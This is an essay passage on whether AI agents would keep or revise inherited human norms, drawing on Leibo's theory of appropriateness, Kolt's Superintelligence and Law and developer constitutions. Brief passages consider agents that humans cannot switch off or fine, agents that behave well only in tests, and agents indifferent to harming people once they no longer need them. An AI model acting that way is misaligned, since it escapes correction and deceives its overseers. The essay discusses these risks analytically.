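Leibo and colleagues give reasons to doubt that anyone can look at human norms entirely from the outside and decide what to do with them, as the agents discussed so far have done. In their theory of appropriateness, people usually act by completing a pattern, much as a language model does. They ask what a person like them does in a situation like this, and rarely calculate which option has the best consequences. They follow norms in the same way, mostly without deliberating.

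Many of these norms are implicit. For example, people agree on whether someone is standing too close to a stranger, but nobody could state the exact rule. Leibo and colleagues also argue that a society lasts because it has ways of resolving conflicts between people who want different things, and that it doesn't need shared goals. Those methods would suit the pi and paperclip agents.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, extend the theory to reasoning. Some academic disciplines prefer logical argument and others prefer narrative, and their members learn which kind of justification their colleagues accept. The paper concludes that rationality is itself a norm that varies between communities. Game theorists, by contrast, usually assume that agents try to maximise a payoff that the theorist specifies.

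If this is right, an agent outside any community would have no norms, including standards of rationality. An agent trained on human writing wouldn't be outside one, even alone on an asteroid, because it would have absorbed a community's patterns. It could reject many human norms, but only by relying on other human norms, such as those about what counts as a good reason. It could therefore revise the norms it inherited a few at a time, but couldn't discard them all at once.

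The theory is less convincing about an agent that never learned from humans. Whether the pi agent has calculated a digit correctly doesn't depend on anyone's approval. A bad method produces wrong digits, so some standards of reasoning can be tested independently of any community. Leibo and colleagues claim that their account is simpler than rational-choice theories, but it makes the substantial assumption that everyone has something like a large language model in their head. They also admit that they have less to say about how culture began, which is the situation two agents of alien design would face if they had no shared culture.

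### The cost of switching

A new norm may be better than an old one but still not be worth adopting. Suppose agents meet at random in pairs. If both follow the old norm, each gets 10. If both follow the new one, each gets 12. If they follow different norms, they get nothing. An agent gains by switching only if more than 10/22 of the others, or about 45 per cent, have switched.

Agents also do worse during the change. If half of them have switched, the average payoff falls from 10 to 5.5. If that lasts for ten rounds, the agents lose 45 each on average, and they need 23 rounds at the new payoff of 12 to make up the loss.

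Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right just before 5 a.m. on 3 September 1967. It banned most traffic for several hours and had everyone else change sides at the same time, so that drivers weren't using both systems at once. Software agents with accurate clocks could make this kind of switch much more easily. Once they had agreed on a new message format, they could all adopt it in the same millisecond.

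Human institutions can't change quickly. A couple with a 30-year mortgage have made plans that depend on property law, and so have their bank, their insurer and the people who expect to inherit the house. Courts, land registries and millions of contracts also rely on that law. An agent that needs electricity from a human company would find it much easier to sign an ordinary contract than to persuade the company to adopt a new kind of agreement.

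Two superintelligent agents that had both learned from human writing might also start with human law, such as contract law, because each would know it, know that the other knew it, and so on. They could use it as a precedent at first and revise it later, even if neither thought it was the best system. This advantage might not last, since agents that exchange thousands of messages a second could soon have more experience of dealing with each other than of human law. Agents that no longer needed humans would also have little reason to care whether switching to other rules harmed people.

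### Law that its subjects help to write

In *Superintelligence and Law*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt expects AI agents to take on three roles in human legal systems. They will be subjects of law, because their actions can break it; consumers of law, when they sign contracts or go to court; and producers and enforcers of law. A Brazilian city government already used AI to draft legislation in 2023.

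Human law fits AI agents badly because negligence depends on what a "reasonable person" would have done, and most crimes require a guilty mind. Kolt describes two ways to adapt. Lawmakers could revise the concepts, for instance by defining a reasonable robot, or they could leave the law as it is and designers could build agents that avoid anything that would be illegal if a human did it. But billions of agents could together do serious damage through small decisions that are each harmless and legal. This problem has rarely come up in human law, although pollution is a similar case.

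Punishment may not work either, because humans might be unable to switch off or fine an agent more capable than they are, and even if they could, the penalty might not deter it. Kolt therefore considers agents with what Hart called an internal point of view, meaning that they accept the law as a standard for their own behaviour. Such an agent would obey even when nobody was watching, and might follow a law's purpose as well as its wording. Nobody knows how to build one reliably, or how to tell it from an agent that only behaves well in tests.

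An unchanged law can have a new effect when machines enforce it. If the fine for speeding is $200 and the police catch one offence in a hundred, drivers pay an average of $2 per offence. If machines catch every offence, drivers pay $200 for each one, which makes the law a hundred times harsher. Chiao thinks the limits on human attention make the rule of law valuable, and those limits also make the law milder. Kolt worries that perfect enforcement would also end civil disobedience, and that people challenging a law could be punished before they get a hearing.

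AI agents that make law could replace inherited human norms even if no one chose to discard them. They might write lenient rules for their own transactions, or change rules faster than people can learn them. Since developers build many agents from a few base models, one model's bias could affect both legislation and court rulings. Kolt expects law and AI to change each other, and warns that humans could end up with a legal system they no longer understand or take part in.

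### What developers ask for

Developers already have to choose between keeping and revising human norms when they write instructions for their models. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution describing how it wants its Claude models to think and behave. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), the constitution contrasts clear rules, which make a model predictable and easier to evaluate, with judgement, which works better in situations that nobody foresaw. The constitution relies mainly on judgement, with a few absolute prohibitions.

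It allows Claude to reach unusual conclusions when discussing ethics, but says Claude should have a very strong tendency to behave conventionally and to respect basic values that most people share, such as honesty and opposition to murder. If Claude's reasoning leads it to violate those values, it should suspect that the reasoning has gone wrong. An agent that followed this could propose a revision to human norms, but would not act on it unilaterally.

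The May 2024 first draft of OpenAI's comparable document, the Model Spec, asked models to respect social norms and applicable law. Kolt notes that breaking the law isn't among the absolute prohibitions in Anthropic's constitution, and suggests that governments could require such documents to include it. He also points out that several Claude models helped to draft the constitution that Claude is supposed to follow.

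These documents state what companies want, which training may not produce. They also apply to systems that humans can still correct. But Anthropic's rule about suspicious conclusions makes sense for more capable agents too, if they have any doubt about their own reasoning. It resembles Hayek's advice because the agent treats many people's agreement as evidence that it might have missed something.

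### Inherited errors

One objection to relying on inherited norms is that many people have agreed on terrible ones. Slavery was legal in successful societies for thousands of years. Hayek's process of selection favours customs that help a group grow or win, even if they ruin the lives of some of the group's members. Other harmful customs, such as foot-binding, have survived only because nobody could abandon them alone. An agent that treated a custom's age as proof of its value would have defended both slavery and foot-binding.

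Machines can also preserve norms that people are giving up. According to *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots*, researchers have used children's stories to teach artificial agents what behaviour is normal. Even stories from ten years ago may contain ideas about parenting that have gone out of fashion. Robots that act on those ideas may keep them alive.

An agent that revised norms would need to tell improvements from mere changes. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, argue that a list of preferences isn't enough for this. It would show that people once accepted slavery and later rejected it, but not their reasons, so the shift would look like a change of taste. They want AI systems to represent why people value things, so that a system could recognise the later view as a better application of ideas about human dignity. They concede that this work is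 still mostly theoretical. Street would also ask what makes the later view better, apart from our now holding it.

A superintelligent agent might see some of our errors long before we do, as a few people saw that slavery was wrong when most did not. But it could also be mistaken. If it changes 200 rules and each change has a 99 per cent chance of being an improvement, there is only about a 13 per cent chance that all of them are. The more changes it made at once, the harder it would be to work out which one had caused a problem. Making them one at a time would let it see what each one did and reverse it, and would give the people affected a chance to object.
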